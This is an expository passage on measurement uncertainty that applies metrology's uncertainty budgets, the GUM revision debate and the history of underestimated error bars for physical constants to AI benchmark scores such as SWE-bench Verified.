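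In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the problems and found a larger effect. The new tests rejected 19.78 percent of the passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Some of those rejections may be unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team found that, for 53 problems, tests added in their first version depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. The team revised or removed those tests before calculating the results, but the episode shows how easily stricter tests can reintroduce the fault that OpenAI found.

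If the measurand requires a correct patch, the budget needs another line. Limits of 6.2 and 16.6 points give a correction of −11.4 points with a standard uncertainty of 3.0 points. The next table shows the effect of this change and several others, each made separately.

| Change to the budget | Corrected score (%) | Combined standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 4.2 |
| Harness: no best guess, so rectangular from 0 to 4.3 | 90.1 | 4.3 |
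| Faulty tests: every arithmetically possible value, −2.5 to +12.9 | 90.2 | 5.4 |
| Contamination: rectangular from 6.0 to 11.2, from Chen and colleagues | 85.3 | 3.6 |
| Faulty tests and contamination: correlation of 0.5 | 89.9 | 5.0 |
| Success requires a correct patch, not just a passing one | 78.5 | 5.2 |

The definition of success changes the score more than any other choice. Among the original lines, the contamination estimate has the largest effect on the score, and the limits for faulty tests have the largest effect on the uncertainty. The harness line, which CAISI's note is about, has little effect. The uncertainty in the contamination row falls because the published drops span a narrower range than the experts' opinions. That does not make it a better entry, since the effect on Opus 4.8 may lie outside the range of three other models' results.

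### Correcting for a known direction

Leaving the score at 87.1 percent and widening the interval until it covers everything is a poor choice, as CAISI's mathematics results show. For those tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

Suppose another evaluator tests a model without that prompt, gets 90 percent, and wants to know how it would score with the prompt. If the evaluator takes the effect to be 5 to 10 percentage points, with a rectangular distribution between those limits, the correction is +7.5 points with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points, and the corrected score is 97.5 percent. An evaluator who widened the uncertainty instead of correcting the score would have to combine the 7.5 and the 1.4, which gives 7.6 points. With $k = 2$, the interval would run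 from 75 to 105 percent. It would be centred on a value the evaluator knows to be too low, the evidence rules out every score in its lower half, and scores above 100 percent are impossible.

The same applies to the harness line for Opus 4.8. Without a correction, its standard uncertainty would rise from 0.9 to 2.1 points, and the interval would extend as far down as up, even though CAISI expects its scores to be too low rather than too high.

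The evaluator has to correct both for effects that raise the score and for effects that lower it. Correcting for the harness and the faulty tests but not for contamination would raise Opus 4.8's score to about 94 percent, and a developer has a motive to stop there. All the corrections together raise the score by only 2.8 points because the effects partly cancel, which nobody could have known before estimating each one.

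### Counting the same error twice

Several entries that look reasonable would count something already in the budget twice. One, as with *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, is a separate line for run-to-run variation. An entry of 1 point, in line with Bjarnason and colleagues' results, would raise CAISI's figure from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

A separate line for the system prompt would overlap with the harness line, because the gap between CAISI's score and Anthropic's reflects the combined effect of the prompt, the harness and the token budget. Messing's 3.5 points for the interaction between models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench would also overlap with the harness line, so an evaluator could use that figure instead of the gap, but not in addition to it.

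Adding the full 1.5-point gap to CAISI's 87.1 would also cause a problem, because the result, 88.6, is Anthropic's score. CAISI's measurement and its run-to-run variation would cancel out, although the budget would still list that variation. The triangular distribution avoids most of this because it gives the best guess only one-third weight in the correction. If CAISI's score was 1 point too high by chance, the measured gap is 1 point too small and the correction is a third of a point too small. Including this negative correlation between the score and the correction would lower the combined uncertainty only from 4.2 to 4.1, so the budget can ignore it.

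Faulty tests and contamination overlap most. If the model passed a faulty problem from memory, the faulty-test line already removes that pass by counting only the sound problems, and a contamination estimate for the whole benchmark would remove it again. The 31 almost impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved were worth 6.2 points, so the error from double counting could be larger than the whole contamination correction. The experts should therefore estimate the inflation on sound problems only. The drops that Chen and colleagues measured come from a benchmark that still contains the faulty problems, which is another reason not to enter them in the budget directly.

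Two lines in the budget overlap or are correlated if eliminating the source of error behind one would change the figure for the other.

### Guesses and false precision

An obvious objection is that most of this budget is guesswork. Three people's opinions about memorization contribute more to the total than 489 test results. Those opinions are invented here, and would be weak evidence even if they were real. Reporting "4.2" makes the figure look like a measurement. Two competent evaluators could read the same papers and arrive at 4 and 6, whereas anyone can recalculate CAISI's 1.5 from the score and the number of problems. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could also choose experts likely to give it.

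The usual reply is that leaving a line out is also a guess, because it sets the effect to exactly zero with no uncertainty, and almost nobody who has read the audits believes that. For example, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. After the later audit, it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An evaluator who left faulty tests out of a SWE-bench Pro budget in February would in effect have assumed that there were none. Using the 16 percent from SWE-bench Verified would have given a little over half of OpenAI's later estimate, which is much closer than zero.

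The reply does not justify every guess, because a correction moves the estimate. If Opus 4.8 gained nothing from contamination, subtracting 4 points makes the estimate less accurate. The reply also does not justify reporting the decimal places, which are useful only for checking the arithmetic. The objection is therefore right about how to present the budget, but the budget is still worth drawing up. The evaluator should first report the reproducible figure of 87.1 percent, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points from items and runs, and then separately report about 90 percent, with a standard uncertainty of about 4 points, which includes the effects estimated by judgment.

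Publishing the table with the result also lets readers replace any line they disagree with, which they could not do with 87.1 ± 1.5 alone. Someone who is sure that contamination added nothing can delete that line and get 93.9 percent with a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points. Someone who thinks the experts were too lenient can enter a larger correction.

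## The revision of the GUM: frequentist and Bayesian readings of uncertainty

The uncertainty budget for Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-bench Verified score combined 1.5 points calculated from test results with 2.6 points based on experts' opinions. The GUM permits this, but the two numbers rest on different ideas of probability, and metrologists disagree about what the total means. The JCGM's attempt to settle the matter by rewriting the GUM failed in 2015.

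### Two meanings of probability

In BIPM's *Talk presented to CCT workshop 21 May 2014* (2014), a speaker from New Zealand's national measurement laboratory uses a coin to explain the difference between the frequentist and Bayesian readings. The speaker asks for the probability of heads before tossing the coin, and again after tossing it and hiding it under a hand. Most people answer 50 percent both times. A frequentist, for whom probability is the long-run frequency of a repeatable event, accepts only the first answer, because the hidden coin has already landed. A Bayesian, for whom probability is a degree of belief, accepts both.

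The length of a gauge block is fixed but unknown. To a frequentist, a 95 percent interval for that length is one produced by a method whose intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time. To a Bayesian, there is a 95 percent probability that this particular interval contains the true length. Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, defend the frequentist view but admit that most people probably read calibration certificates the Bayesian way.

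The GUM mixes frequentist and Bayesian views of uncertainty. A Type A standard uncertainty is a frequentist estimate with degrees of freedom, a Type B one is the standard deviation of a distribution that expresses belief, and the laboratory combines them. *Revision of the GUM* (Bich, 2014) found the same split between the definition of uncertainty, which is Bayesian because it concerns the values one could attribute to the measurand, and the usual calculation, which is frequentist.

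Willink and White think the mixture was an accident. In its full report, the 1980 working group behind INC-1 assigned variances to errors and treated a systematic error as one draw from a population of possible errors. On that reading, the temperature difference between the two gauge blocks is one of many that such a test bed might produce. The standard uncertainty is still 0.029 °C, but it no longer describes a belief. INC-1 itself did not make this clear, and the GUM's drafters described some Type B evaluations as beliefs about the quantity. O'Hagan and Cox (2023), in *Simple informative prior distributions for Type A uncertainty evaluation in metrology*, rely on a different passage, which justifies combining the two types on the ground that every statement of uncertainty is ultimately the metrologist's judgement.

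The frequentist reading works for the test bed because a laboratory could use it many times. It fits contamination poorly, because nobody can say what population Opus 4.8's memorized solutions were drawn from, so the experts' 2.6 points make more sense as a statement of belief.

### Four runs and three runs

Supplement 1, the 2008 document that introduced the JCGM's Monte Carlo method, uses a probability distribution to describe what the laboratory knows about each input. It does this even for inputs based on repeated readings, and for those inputs its results differ from the GUM's.

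Suppose a model's scores in four runs of a benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 points. The GUM gives the average a standard uncertainty of 2/√4, or 1.0 point. Supplement 1 starts from a prior that treats all values of the true mean, and all values of the logarithm of the true standard deviation, as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on the average and scaled by $s/\sqrt{n}$. A t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has a variance of $\nu/(\nu-2)$, so the standard uncertainty is

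$$u = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n-3}}$$

For four runs this is 1.0 × √3, or 1.7 points.

| Runs | GUM (points) | Supplement 1 (points) | 95 percent interval, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | Undefined | ± 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 | ± 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.26 | ± 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.72 | ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.47 | ± 0.9 |

The intervals agree because both methods take them from the same t-distribution. The GUM accounts for the small number of runs with a larger coverage factor, 3.18 here, while Supplement 1 uses a larger standard uncertainty.

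With three runs, the t-distribution has infinite variance because its tails are so heavy. A Monte Carlo program would still print a standard deviation, but it would tend to increase with the number of draws. Even a small component of this kind makes the standard uncertainty of the whole budget undefined. Suppose the 1-point run-to-run component in the budget for a score of 70 ± 9 percent came from three runs. The GUM's total standard uncertainty would still be 4.6 points. Under Supplement 1 it would be undefined, although the 95 percent interval would barely change.

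AI evaluators often have only three values from which to estimate a spread. When the values come from repeated runs, evaluators can easily fix this by using the question-level results. Three runs of 198 questions give up to 396 degrees of freedom instead of 2, and the two methods then agree to within 1 percent. This doesn't help with Messing's three AILuminate graders, or with a model tested in three harnesses, because the three values are the only evidence about the spread in those cases.

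The frequentist and Bayesian intervals can differ when several inputs have few readings. Willink and White consider a sum of many inputs, each with four readings. Some of the estimated standard deviations are too small by chance and others too large, so their errors mostly cancel, and the frequentist interval contains the true value 95 percent of the time. Supplement 1 widens every component, so its interval is 1.7 times as wide and would contain the true value about 99.9 percent of the time.

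Under Supplement 2 (2011), which covers several measurands at once, the standard uncertainty of one quantity increases with the number of others that the laboratory measured alongside it. If an evaluator recorded accuracy, cost and time in six runs and analysed them together, the standard uncertainty of the accuracy would be √5 (about 2.2) times the GUM's figure, compared with 1.3 times if the evaluator had recorded only accuracy.

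### The draft that laboratories rejected

Bich wanted to remove these inconsistencies by bringing the GUM into line with its supplements. Under the plan presented in 2014, every standard uncertainty would be the exact standard deviation of a state-of-knowledge distribution. The GUM would drop degrees of freedom and the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. It would keep the distinction between Type A and Type B, though the distinction would no longer have a scientific basis.

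Bich also planned to offer coverage intervals based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, or on Gauss's, which holds for a broad class of them. Chebyshev's inequality requires an interval of ± 4.47 standard uncertainties to guarantee 95 percent coverage. For the four runs, that gives ± 7.7 points instead of ± 3.2. A laboratory that knew its readings were roughly normal would have little reason to accept such a wide interval.

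JCGM circulated the draft in December 2014. According to Meija, in *Guides in Metrology*, the great majority of comments strongly opposed replacing the existing guide. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which Meija represents on the working group, took a similar view to ISO and the national laboratories of the United States, Germany, Canada and France. Many respondents saw too little justification for the change, and many thought it would cost calibration and testing laboratories too much when the existing guide served them well. Some raised technical problems, including the treatment of components with very few degrees of freedom.

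JCGM's *Minutes of the meeting held on Monday 15 May 2017* (2017) report more than 1,000 comments, including some duplicates, and refer to the working group's "perceived loss of credibility". The rejection was not a judgment on Bayesian statistics, since most of the objections Meija describes would apply to any costly change with small practical benefits.

### The case for using prior knowledge

O'Hagan and Cox argue that the only coherent way to combine a judgement with data is to treat both as statements of belief. But they also criticize Supplement 1's attempt to start from no knowledge. There is no unique way to represent ignorance, and a laboratory always knows something, because it could not have chosen a suitable instrument without some idea of the value to be measured and of the instrument's errors. Such knowledge is most valuable when samples are small, and samples of three or four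 readings are common in working laboratories.

Their proposal concerns knowledge of how much readings usually scatter. Suppose earlier tests of similar models put the run-to-run standard deviation at 1.5 points, and that this evidence is worth $\nu_0 = 10$ degrees of freedom. With a suitable prior, the four new runs and the earlier evidence combine into a single variance:

$$\frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s^2}{\nu_0 + n - 1} = \frac{10 \times 1.5^2 + 3 \times 2^2}{13} = 2.65$$

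The result is again a t-distribution, now with 13 degrees of freedom. The Bayesian standard uncertainty of the average falls from 1.7 to 0.9 points, and the 95 percent interval shrinks from ± 3.2 to ± 1.8. With three runs and the same standard deviation, the standard uncertainty is 1.0 point, where before it was undefined.

A frequentist can get some of this benefit by pooling old data with new. The gauge block laboratory did something similar when it took its standard deviation from 25 earlier comparisons. The Bayesian method can also use knowledge other than readings, such as a manufacturer's published figures.

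The narrower interval is unreliable if the prior does not fit the new model. If the model's true run-to-run standard deviation were 3 points, for example, the interval would contain its true average only about 80 percent of the time. O'Hagan and Cox therefore want laboratories to justify the prior from experience and check it against the data.

### Whether a 95 percent interval must succeed 95 percent of the time

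Willink and White judge a method by how often it is right. Their example is a biscuit manufacturer in New Zealand, where the law limits how often packets may weigh less than the label states. The manufacturer slightly overfills each packet to allow for weighing errors. If the stated uncertainty is too small, the manufacturer risks prosecution, and if it is too large, the manufacturer gives away biscuits. Because the legal limit is a frequency, the manufacturer cares how often the scale is wrong and by how much.

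The New Zealand speaker showed simulations of the simplest case, a sum of two quantities with a few readings of each. The GUM's intervals were always closer to 95 percent coverage than Supplement 1's, which were too wide. The speaker also pointed out that the simulation held the true values fixed, as frequentists assume, so the result was expected. Bayesian statisticians don't claim that their intervals will have a particular coverage in such a test.

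The method can also fail completely near a physical limit. Willink and White cite Hall's result on quantities like the reflected power in the power-meter example. The symmetric 95 percent interval there never starts below 1 part per million, whatever the readings, so it never contains a smaller true loss. The shortest interval avoids this problem when the readings are near zero.

Another of their examples is wrong. They state that if two quantities each have a true value of 10 and a measurement standard deviation of 3, Supplement 1's interval for the sum of their squares contains the true value less than 90 percent of the time. A direct calculation gives about 95 percent. Coverage falls below 90 percent only when the true values are small compared with the measurement errors.

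Willink and White's objection to flat priors is harder to answer. If a thermometer works by measuring resistance, a prior that is flat in resistance is not flat in temperature, so a flat prior on resistance and a flat prior on temperature give different results. The same problem arises with METR's time horizons, where a prior that is flat in hours is not flat in the logarithm of hours.

O'Hagan and Cox agree that, in practice, about 95 percent of a metrologist's 95 percent intervals should contain the true values over a long period. They show that Bayesian intervals achieve this if the true values behave as though they came from the priors. The disagreement is therefore about whether coverage should be 95 percent whatever the true value is, as frequentists want, or on average over the values that are likely to occur, as Bayesians want.

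With a uniform prior, the symmetric Bayesian intervals for a test of 30 questions have the right coverage on average over accuracies from 0 to 100 percent, but they never contain the true accuracy of a model if it is above 99.92 percent. People who evaluate the strongest models on an easy benchmark may see many such models and few with an accuracy of 40 percent, so the uniform prior is unrealistic for them even by O'Hagan and Cox's standard.

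### Where the revision stands

After the draft failed, JCGM stopped trying to replace the GUM and began building a suite of documents around it. The first new part was GUM-6, the 2020 guide to measurement models, which includes a section on Bayesian statistical models. The 2023 introduction, GUM-1, lists twelve parts. In that list, the 1995 text remains as Part 3, Supplement 1 is to become Part 7, and a part on Bayesian methods is still only planned.

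This arrangement keeps both approaches without reconciling them. JCGM treats the Monte Carlo method of Supplement 1 as the "gold standard" for checking calculations based on the older text. Yet people consult the older text more often. It had 6,874 views on the BIPM website in 2025, compared with 1,471 for Supplement 1. In January 2026, JCGM expected a first draft of the new Part 7 within about six months, and most of the other planned revisions were at an early stage. The working group also held a workshop on AI in November 2025, which concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

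In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object to GUM-1's new definition of uncertainty as doubt. They argue that doubt is a state of mind, and that nobody wants an uncertainty budget to be a list of doubts. They would widen the 1993 definition, which makes uncertainty a parameter, to include other mathematical descriptions, such as whole distributions.

They also object to the phrase "the true value", because most everyday measurands are not defined precisely enough to have only one. A model's accuracy on MMLU also has no single true value when the evaluator has not specified the prompt.

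JCGM put the new definition to about 900 people at a webinar in July 2025. Of the about 450 who responded, two-thirds favoured it, but half wanted more justification. The group that writes ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* then kept the old definition in its final draft, which went to a ballot on 21 April 2026.

### Small samples and priors in HiBayES

AI evaluators face the same choice when data are scarce. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) introduced HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework that uses hierarchical Bayesian models to analyse evaluations. They intended it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when each attempt by an agent is expensive. The models resemble the mixed models for GPQA Diamond, but every unknown has a prior, including the spread between groups of tasks.

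As a simplified example of what the hierarchy does, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in each of several categories and passes all ten in one of them. Its results in the other categories suggest that success rates follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 60 percent. This distribution carries as much weight as six passes and four failures.

| Analysis of ten passes in ten attempts | Estimate (%) | 95 percent interval |
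|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Exact binomial | 100 | 69.2 to 100 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 91.7 | 71.5 to 99.8 |
| Bayesian, using the other categories | 80.0 | 60.4 to 93.9 |

The other categories lower the estimate because a perfect result in ten attempts is partly luck. Their influence shrinks with more data, and 100 passes in 100 attempts would give an estimate of 96.4 percent. A full hierarchical model would estimate the centre and spread of the categories from the same data instead of fixing them in advance.

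This adjustment is most useful when an evaluator picks out the best of many categories, since that category's raw score tends to be too high. It is risky when one category really is exceptional. If the agent's true success rate there is 99 percent, it will pass all ten tasks about 90 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the last interval in the table will exclude the true rate. The method can still have 95 percent coverage averaged over all the categories, but the exceptional category may be the dangerous ability that the evaluator is looking for, so the evaluator should also report the raw count and the exact interval.

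Three groups, such as three graders, provide so little evidence about the true spread that the prior strongly affects the result. An evaluator could base the prior on larger panels, such as Sunkavalli's 12 graders, and then repeat the calculation with a wider prior. If the two results differ much, the evaluator needs more graders to estimate the spread.

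## Whether past uncertainty budgets covered the truth: physical constants

In 1983 metrologists fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and redefined the metre to match. Many older measurements of the speed of light came with a stated uncertainty, so we can now check whether it was large enough. We can do the same for other quantities that later experimenters measured much more precisely. These checks matter because an uncertainty budget can include only the errors that someone thought of.

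### The speed of light

Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describe an early case, Alfred Cornu's 1876 value of 300,400 ± 300 km/s for the speed of light. Cornu discussed possible errors for about 75 pages but did not add them up. He had aimed for a precision of 0.1 percent from the start, and he stated that as his uncertainty after arguing that each source of error was small enough to be consistent with it. His value was 608 km/s too high, about twice the stated uncertainty.

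Later experimenters stated much smaller uncertainties. The values below come from Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, and the last two columns compare them with the modern value.

| Result | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error | Error divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
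| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 | 1.0 |

Individually, most of the results before 1942 are only moderately bad, but they are all too low by about the same amount. Averaging them as if they were independent gives 299,773 ± 5, which reduces the uncertainty but not the error. The physicist Raymond Birge, who drew on these and other measurements, recommended a value with an even smaller uncertainty, and its error was four times that uncertainty.

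In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002), a reprint of their 1986 paper, Henrion and Fischhoff compared the values that experts had recommended for several constants over the years with the best modern ones. According to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft US government report that summarizes the study, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not include today's value for about 25 years.

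That error bar extended one standard deviation on each side, so it should be expected to miss the true value about a third of the time. Successive recommendations also reused many of the same experiments, so the 25 years represent far fewer than 25 independent failures. But the error bar on a recommended value is supposed to include every source of uncertainty, and Henrion and Fischhoff found similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron.

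### How often measurements disagree

A few famous constants might be unusual. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Most of these quantities have no exactly known value, so Bailey compared the measurements with each other. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey calculated

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

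which is the disagreement divided by its combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normal, $z$ should exceed 2 in about 5 percent of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

| Measurements | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 3 | $z$ above 5 | Limit that contains 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
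| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |

An interval that contains 95 percent of the disagreements would have to be about twice the textbook width in medicine, particle physics and nuclear physics, and nearly four times the textbook width for physical constants. The figure for physical constants is based on only seven constants, and the gravitational constant alone raises it noticeably. The stated uncertainties predict how often small disagreements occur much better than they predict large ones. In particle physics, disagreements of more than 5 standard uncertainties are about 40,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. The distributions are closer to Student's t with two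 to four degrees of freedom than to a normal distribution.

Stated uncertainties were also too small in other records. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (López-Corredoira, 2024) collected 163 values of the rate at which the universe expands. The sum of their squared deviations from the average, each divided by its stated variance, was 580, but accurate error bars would have given about 162. The error bars would have to be 1.9 times as wide, or √(580/162), to fit the scatter. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with later ones at least four times as precise. The distribution fitted to those results implies a 95 percent interval of about ± 3.9 stated uncertainties, twice the usual width. Measurements of the free neutron's lifetime became steadily more accurate, but their errors did not shrink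 relative to their stated uncertainties.

Much of this history predates the GUM. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, complained that physicists often based their stated errors on the scatter of one laboratory's readings. The GUM was meant to end that practice, but the problem persists. Most of Bailey's comparisons between laboratories date from after 2000. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found that the stated uncertainties of chemical analyses with GUM budgets tended to be substantially smaller than the spread between laboratories.

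Physical measurements, such as lengths and masses, did better when Bailey selected only those from six leading national laboratories. Their disagreements nearly followed a normal distribution, although disagreements above 5 would still be about a thousand times as common as under that distribution. Chemical measurements from the same six laboratories had large disagreements about as often as those from other laboratories. Laboratories that share an error agree with each other, so Bailey treats these figures as a lower limit on how often large errors occur.

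### Why budgets miss errors

Some errors come from effects that nobody suspected. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, stray current from electric trains flowed through the machine and changed its magnetic field, which affected measurements of a particle's mass for years before anyone noticed. At NIST, a ring that held radioactive samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of half-lives. Combining the listed components more carefully would not have helped in either case, because the budgets did not include these effects.

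An error can also come from a familiar input whose stated uncertainty is too small. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the electron's charge was wrong by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because the accepted value for the viscosity of air was wrong, which physicists took 15 years to discover. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 1.5, so an error of 0.4 percent in the viscosity produced the 0.6 percent error in the charge.

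When experimenters share a method or an assumption, their results can agree and still be wrong. This might explain some of the agreement on the speed of light before 1942, but Birge later pointed out that those experimenters had used four completely different methods. Their results also agreed twice as well as their stated uncertainties predicted. Four independent results with the uncertainties in the table above would have only about a 1 percent chance of agreeing as closely as the first four do.

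Birge's explanation was that a new experiment usually gives strange results at first, and the investigator looks for faults only until the result is near the accepted value. Each correction may be justified, but faults that push the result away from the accepted value get more attention than faults that push it towards that value. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which gives Birge's explanation some support. Shared methods could produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't settle which cause is more important.

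Birge's judgement may also have contributed. The 1935 experiment produced nearly 3,000 readings with a sharp peak and long tails. Birge treated the peak as good data and the tails as bad, which gave the uncertainty of 6 km/s. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, and the result was wrong by only 1.4 times that. In *Dark uncertainty*, the Analytical Methods Committee (2012) likewise suggests that, besides overlooking components of uncertainty, chemists may unconsciously select the information they use to assess it.

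People also tend to be overconfident when they estimate ranges. CCSP summarizes laboratory studies in which people estimated well-known quantities by giving ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time. The ranges missed it 5 to 50 percent of the time. Most of these people were not experts working on their own subject, but the result is a reason to distrust narrow Type B entries based on opinion.

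In Bailey's model of how such errors survive, researchers test a result by changing the conditions, and they investigate when the answers disagree by more than expected. These checks usually reveal large errors but often miss small ones. If the number of possible errors falls with their size as a power $\alpha$, then after $N$ independent checks the remaining errors follow roughly a t-distribution with $N - 1 + \alpha$ degrees of freedom. The observed two to four degrees of freedom would mean that researchers typically make only a few independent checks, however many they report.

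### Starting from the spread

Metrologists can measure uncertainty from the top down instead of building it up from its components. Several laboratories measure the same thing independently, and the spread of their results shows the combined effect of everything that differs between them, including effects nobody listed. Thompson and Ellison named the part of the uncertainty that budgets miss "dark uncertainty", because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

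A common model writes the result of laboratory $j$ as

$$x_j = \mu + \lambda_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\mu$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_j$ is an error of the size the laboratory's budget predicts. The extra term $\lambda_j$ is an error of unknown origin that belongs to that laboratory, and its standard deviation $\tau$ is the dark uncertainty. The analyst estimates $\tau$ from how much the results scatter beyond what the budgets allow.

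The top-down method needs a fair number of laboratories and doesn't identify the cause of a disagreement. Like a crossed study of graders, it also can't detect an error that all the participants share. For example, it would have shown no dark uncertainty in the measurements of the speed of light available in 1941.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant $G$ sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. Gravity between objects small enough for a laboratory is so weak that $G$ is among the least precisely known constants. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, analysed 16 modern results. Six of them, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², show the problem:

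| Experiment | Value | Stated standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2000 | 6.674255 | 0.000092 |
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 |
| JILA (Colorado), 2010 | 6.67260 | 0.00025 |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 |
| HUST (Wuhan), first method, 2018 | 6.674184 | 0.000078 |
| HUST (Wuhan), second method, 2018 | 6.674484 | 0.000078 |

The JILA result and the later BIPM result differ by ten times their combined standard uncertainty. Even the two results from the same university in Wuhan differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty. Across all 16 experiments, the standard deviation of the values is 0.00109, about four times the median stated uncertainty of 0.00026.

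To test whether the results are consistent, an analyst divides each one's deviation from the weighted average by its stated uncertainty, then squares and adds them:

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{(x_j - \bar x)^2}{u_j^2}$$

For 16 consistent results, $Q$ should be about 15, but here it is 198. One remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by the Birge ratio, √(198/15) = 3.6, which brings $Q$ down to 15. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the constants, uses a stricter rule, enlarging the uncertainties by a common factor until every result is within two uncertainties of the average. The worst result here is 7.8 stated uncertainties from the average, so the factor is 7.8/2 = 3.9.

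The alternative is to estimate $\tau$. The usual formula, from DerSimonian and Laird, uses the weights $w_j = 1/u_j^2$:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q - (n-1)}{\sum w_j - \sum w_j^2 / \sum w_j}$$

This gives a dark uncertainty of 0.00056, about twice the median stated uncertainty of 0.00026. For an experiment with that median uncertainty, four-fifths of the total variance would come from something its budget left out.

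| Treatment of the 16 results | Value of $G$ | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainties accepted as they are | 6.67429 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplied by the Birge ratio, 3.6 | 6.67429 | 0.00014 |
| Multiplied under CODATA's rule, 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Same dark uncertainty added to each | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Dark uncertainty that varies between results | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

*On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement* (Grégis, 2022) quotes CODATA's 2018 value as 6.67430 ± 0.00015, which is almost identical to the value in the third row.

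Multiplying all the uncertainties by the same factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, so the two Wuhan results still have nearly half the influence on the average. That makes sense only if laboratories that state small uncertainties also make small errors. Adding a dark component makes the weights more equal and cuts Wuhan's share to about 17 percent. Merkatas and colleagues object that this penalizes results near the centre as heavily as those far away, and their own model (the last row) assigns more dark uncertainty to the outliers. They also criticize CODATA's rule, because among 16 perfectly consistent results there is a 53 percent chance that at least one would lie more than two uncertainties from the average. The choice of method matters less than the decision to enlarge the uncertainty at all, since every method at least triples it.

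Researchers have since found mistakes in several experiments. An earlier Wuhan value rose by 3.4 times its stated uncertainty after corrections for displaced air and uneven density in the masses. The BIPM team had applied a density correction twice in 2014, though this changed the result by only half its uncertainty. These corrections did not bring the results into agreement.

NIST then repeated the BIPM measurement with the same apparatus, slightly modified. The online abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of 6.67366 ± 0.00020, which is 2.81 parts in 10,000 lower than BIPM's. The two values differ by about seven times their combined uncertainty, so at least one of the two budgets probably omits something important. Nobody yet knows which budgets were right for $G$, unlike for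 the speed of light.

### Whether to add an allowance for the unknown

Shlyakhter proposed multiplying stated uncertainties by a safety factor based on past errors in the same field. Isaac explains that the JCGM rejects large arbitrary additions for unknown effects and wants every component justified. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this choice a dilemma between safety and precision.

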